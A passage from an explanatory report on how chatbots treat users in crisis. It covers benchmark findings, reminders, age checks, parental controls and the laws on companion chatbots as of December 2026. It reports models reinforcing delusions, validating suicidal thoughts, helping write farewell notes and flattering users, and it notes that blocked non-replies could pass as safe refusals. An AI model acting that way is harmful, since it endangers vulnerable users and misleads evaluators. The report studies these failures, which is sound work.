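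OpenAI's figures and this test are compatible, because a model can improve a great deal and still do badly. OpenAI compared new replies with old ones, while the researchers compared replies to ill users with replies to well users. However, the researchers used single messages, and at least two newer versions of ChatGPT had come out by the time they published. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that single messages may understate the problem, because models tend to get worse in long conversations.

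### How newer models handle a crisis

Axios' *Study* (2026) describes tests from the second half of that year in which Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models were far less likely than earlier ones to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with a farewell note or a story about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Some recommended support and supplied the note in the same reply.

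*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at what a good reply contains. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, each with a checklist for judging the reply, and the researchers ran them on 25 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Three language models marked the replies, after the researchers had checked their marking against clinicians' judgements. At least two of the three were also among the 25 being tested. The typical model met 71.4% of the weighted criteria, and the best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88.4%.

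The models were much better at avoiding harm than at helping. The typical model met 94.5% of the criteria for harmless replies but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when models fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one recommended step towards outside help 35.3% of the time. In a sample of 200 conversations with such an omission, the model still offered some route to human help in 94.5%, though it was sometimes too general or came only in an earlier reply.

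The ranking of models is less reliable than this overall pattern. Longer replies tended to meet more criteria, and when the researchers adjusted for length, Muse Spark fell from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues work at Scale AI, in which Meta bought a 49% stake in 2025. A different panel of marking models produced almost the same ranking, which makes bias in the marking less likely but doesn't show whether the checklists use the right criteria.

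Claude Fable 5's failures came from the 7.5% of attempts in which it gave no final reply, apparently because a filter had blocked it. The filter acted in 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming agitated, but in only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. These missing replies would have counted in the model's favor on a test that treated every refusal as safe. The researchers used a developer interface, so users of the Claude app may not have encountered the same filter. The newer Fable 5.1 failed to reply much less often.

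Models also differ in how soon they ask about suicidal intent. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 asked a simulated teenage girl about it in their first reply. Gemini 3.1 Pro later described her wish to escape as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions, while Grok 4.3 gave crisis numbers but also validated her suicidal thoughts.

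*DelusionEval* tested how newer models respond to delusions by replaying parts of real conversations from 18 people who had come to harm and having the models write the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief, in 50.3% of its new replies, GPT-5.4 in 15.6%, and Grok 4.20 in about 70%. Adding 350 earlier messages to the conversation raised the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

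404 Media described a test of five models that found the reverse for the safest ones, which became more cautious as the conversation continued. The two tests used different models and conversations, which may explain the conflict. In *DelusionEval*, the added history contained replies from an older chatbot that had often encouraged the user, and the newer models may have imitated those replies. But *DelusionEval* found that length mattered even after accounting for the older chatbot's behaviour, so the conflict remains unresolved.

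OpenAI has tried to address risks that build up slowly. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can consult in a later chat. This means the company keeps sensitive records about some users, though only for a limited time. OpenAI has also trained ChatGPT to recognise danger within one long conversation. In the company's internal tests of such conversations, safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

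All these tests measure replies, and better replies don't necessarily lead to better outcomes. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) points out that no clinical test of general-purpose chatbots has been shown to predict safety among real users at high risk. To find out whether better replies help, a provider would have to compare outcomes for distressed users given different versions of a chatbot, with their consent and medical supervision.

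### Reminders, breaks, age checks and parental controls

Of the features companies put around the model, the one researchers have tested most directly is a reminder that the user is talking to an AI, and the results are discouraging. In an experiment with about 1,600 Americans, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues labelled messages about public policy as written by AI. Readers believed the label, but it did not make the messages less persuasive. The banners in the experiment on personal disputes also did not reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

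A label still helps someone who would otherwise mistake a machine for a person, as most interrogators did with GPT-4.5 in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. It is less useful to someone who opened ChatGPT on purpose. None of these experiments tested whether repeated reminders weaken attachment over several months. A reminder might hurt a lonely person without making them less dependent.

In 2025, OpenAI began prompting users to take a break during long sessions, but no published trial appears to have tested whether these prompts reduce heavy use or distress. Zhao and colleagues found that two weeks without AI assistants slightly reduced loneliness, but a message that users can dismiss with a tap is a much weaker intervention. A reminder after three hours would also probably have reached almost nobody in Fang and colleagues' month-long trial, because no participant averaged more than 28 minutes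 a day with ChatGPT.

Age checks have a similar gap in their evidence. By January 2026 OpenAI had introduced software in most countries that estimates whether a user is under 18. Users it identifies as under 18 get a more protected version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI (2025). Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are under 18, and the software identifies 90 of them but also misclassifies 5% of the adults. It would put 45 adults in the teenage version and leave 10 teenagers in the adult one. Adults can correct the mistake by proving their age, but that means giving a company more personal information. Better age estimates would reduce both errors, but nobody has shown that the protected version prevents harm.

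OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced parental controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's, set quiet hours and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The controls work only if the family sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. An alert could save a teenager's life, but it could also put a teenager with an abusive parent at greater risk. No experiment has compared families with and without the controls.

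Crisis referral has better support. Several tests show that models can recognise danger and suggest help, but they don't show whether people then call. OpenAI says that, before Adam Raine died, ChatGPT told him more than 100 times to seek help, which suggests that counting referrals is a poor way to measure protection.

### The law in December 2026

Legislators have mostly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI and to prepare for users in crisis. The table covers four of the main sets of rules.

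| Law and date in force | Who must comply | Main duties | Enforcement powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law, 5 November 2025 | Operators of AI companions used in the state | Say that the companion isn't human at the start and every three hours; detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243, 1 January 2026 | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose the AI if users could be misled; publish a suicide protocol; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; protect them from sexual content | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
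| China's rules on human-like AI services, 15 July 2026 | Providers of services that imitate human personality and emotional interaction | Disclose the AI; remind users after two hours; respond to signs of self-harm; offer minors no virtual partners or relatives | Regulators can order corrections or suspend a service |
| Article 50 of the EU AI Act, 2 August 2026 | Providers of AI systems that interact directly with people in the EU | Design the system so that people know it is an AI, unless that is obvious | National authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

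The definitions matter because many people use general-purpose chatbots as companions. California's law excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, but its definition could cover ChatGPT, which remembers users and can hold a personal conversation for months. The European duty covers nearly all chatbots but requires much less of them, and it hardly affects a product that everyone already knows is an AI.

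In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and limit their effects on children. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC used its power to study industries, so it was not accusing the companies of wrongdoing or requiring them to change their products.

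The best-known enforcement actions have relied on older laws. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million, partly because it had no effective age checks. The state lawsuits against OpenAI rest mainly on claims that it misled consumers. *DelusionEval* notes that 42 US states have demanded that AI companies protect users from sycophancy and "delusional outputs". These demands address the model's behaviour more directly than disclosure rules do, though they aren't new laws.

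The laws only partly match the evidence. They most often require disclosure, which experiments suggest does little to reduce a chatbot's influence on people who already know what it is. They rarely address excessive agreement, which experiments have shown can change people's judgement. Crisis protocols seem more promising, but a company could have one and its chatbot could still give the incomplete replies that Rein and colleagues found.

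Supporters can reasonably answer that a legislature can't wait years for trials while children are using these products. A reminder that is easy to add may be worth requiring even if it helps only a few people. That argument is weaker for age checks, which require users to give up some privacy, and for reminders that may upset people in distress.

California will start to collect some evidence in July 2027, when companies must begin reporting each year how many crisis referrals they made, along with their protocols. The total will be hard to interpret because a rise could mean better detection, more distress or more false alarms. Legislators could learn more by having companies randomly vary the timing of reminders and publish the effects on use and well-being.

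### Teaching people about chatbots

Public education could reach users of every product, including products from companies that ignore the law. Chen and colleagues' video about how language models work and Chandra and colleagues' simulation of informed users both suggest that education can help.

The objection to education is that people may need the knowledge most when they are least able to apply it, as Ms. A did when she was grieving and short of sleep. Education can also become an excuse for not fixing a faulty product.

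Teaching people practical habits might work better than explaining word prediction. A user could learn to describe a quarrel from the other person's side, start a new chat before asking for a second opinion, and discuss any life-changing idea with someone who knows them. These habits would counter one-sided accounts, the effect of a long history of agreement, and isolation. Schools could test this approach by teaching the habits in randomly chosen classes and checking months later how pupils respond to a flattering chatbot.

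### Tools for particular tasks

Ghosh and colleagues would go further and replace many uses of general chatbots with tools built for particular tasks. A user might move a slider and see how the result changes, or search a set of documents and inspect the passage behind each claim, instead of asking for a finished answer. One of their examples is Google's NotebookLM, which works from sources the user has uploaded and cites them. Users would still have to frame the problem and interpret the results, which should help them keep those skills. Ghosh and colleagues also want governments to favour such tools when they buy software for schools, hospitals and public offices.

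They acknowledge that researchers still need to build and test these alternatives. The best evidence for narrower tools so far comes from products that still rely on conversation. The Harvard physics tutor, the chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints, and the versions of SymptomAI that asked follow-up questions all did better than a less structured alternative on at least one measure. These results support designing a chatbot around a task, but they don't show that removing the chat would help.

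Specialised tools also can't easily replace chatbots, which are useful because people can ask them about anything. Someone with a confusing letter about a debt may not know whether the problem is legal, financial or medical, or therefore which tool to open. Someone using a homework chatbot may start writing about suicide. A tool limited to algebra could avoid giving bad advice by refusing to discuss suicide, but it would still need some way to connect that person with help.
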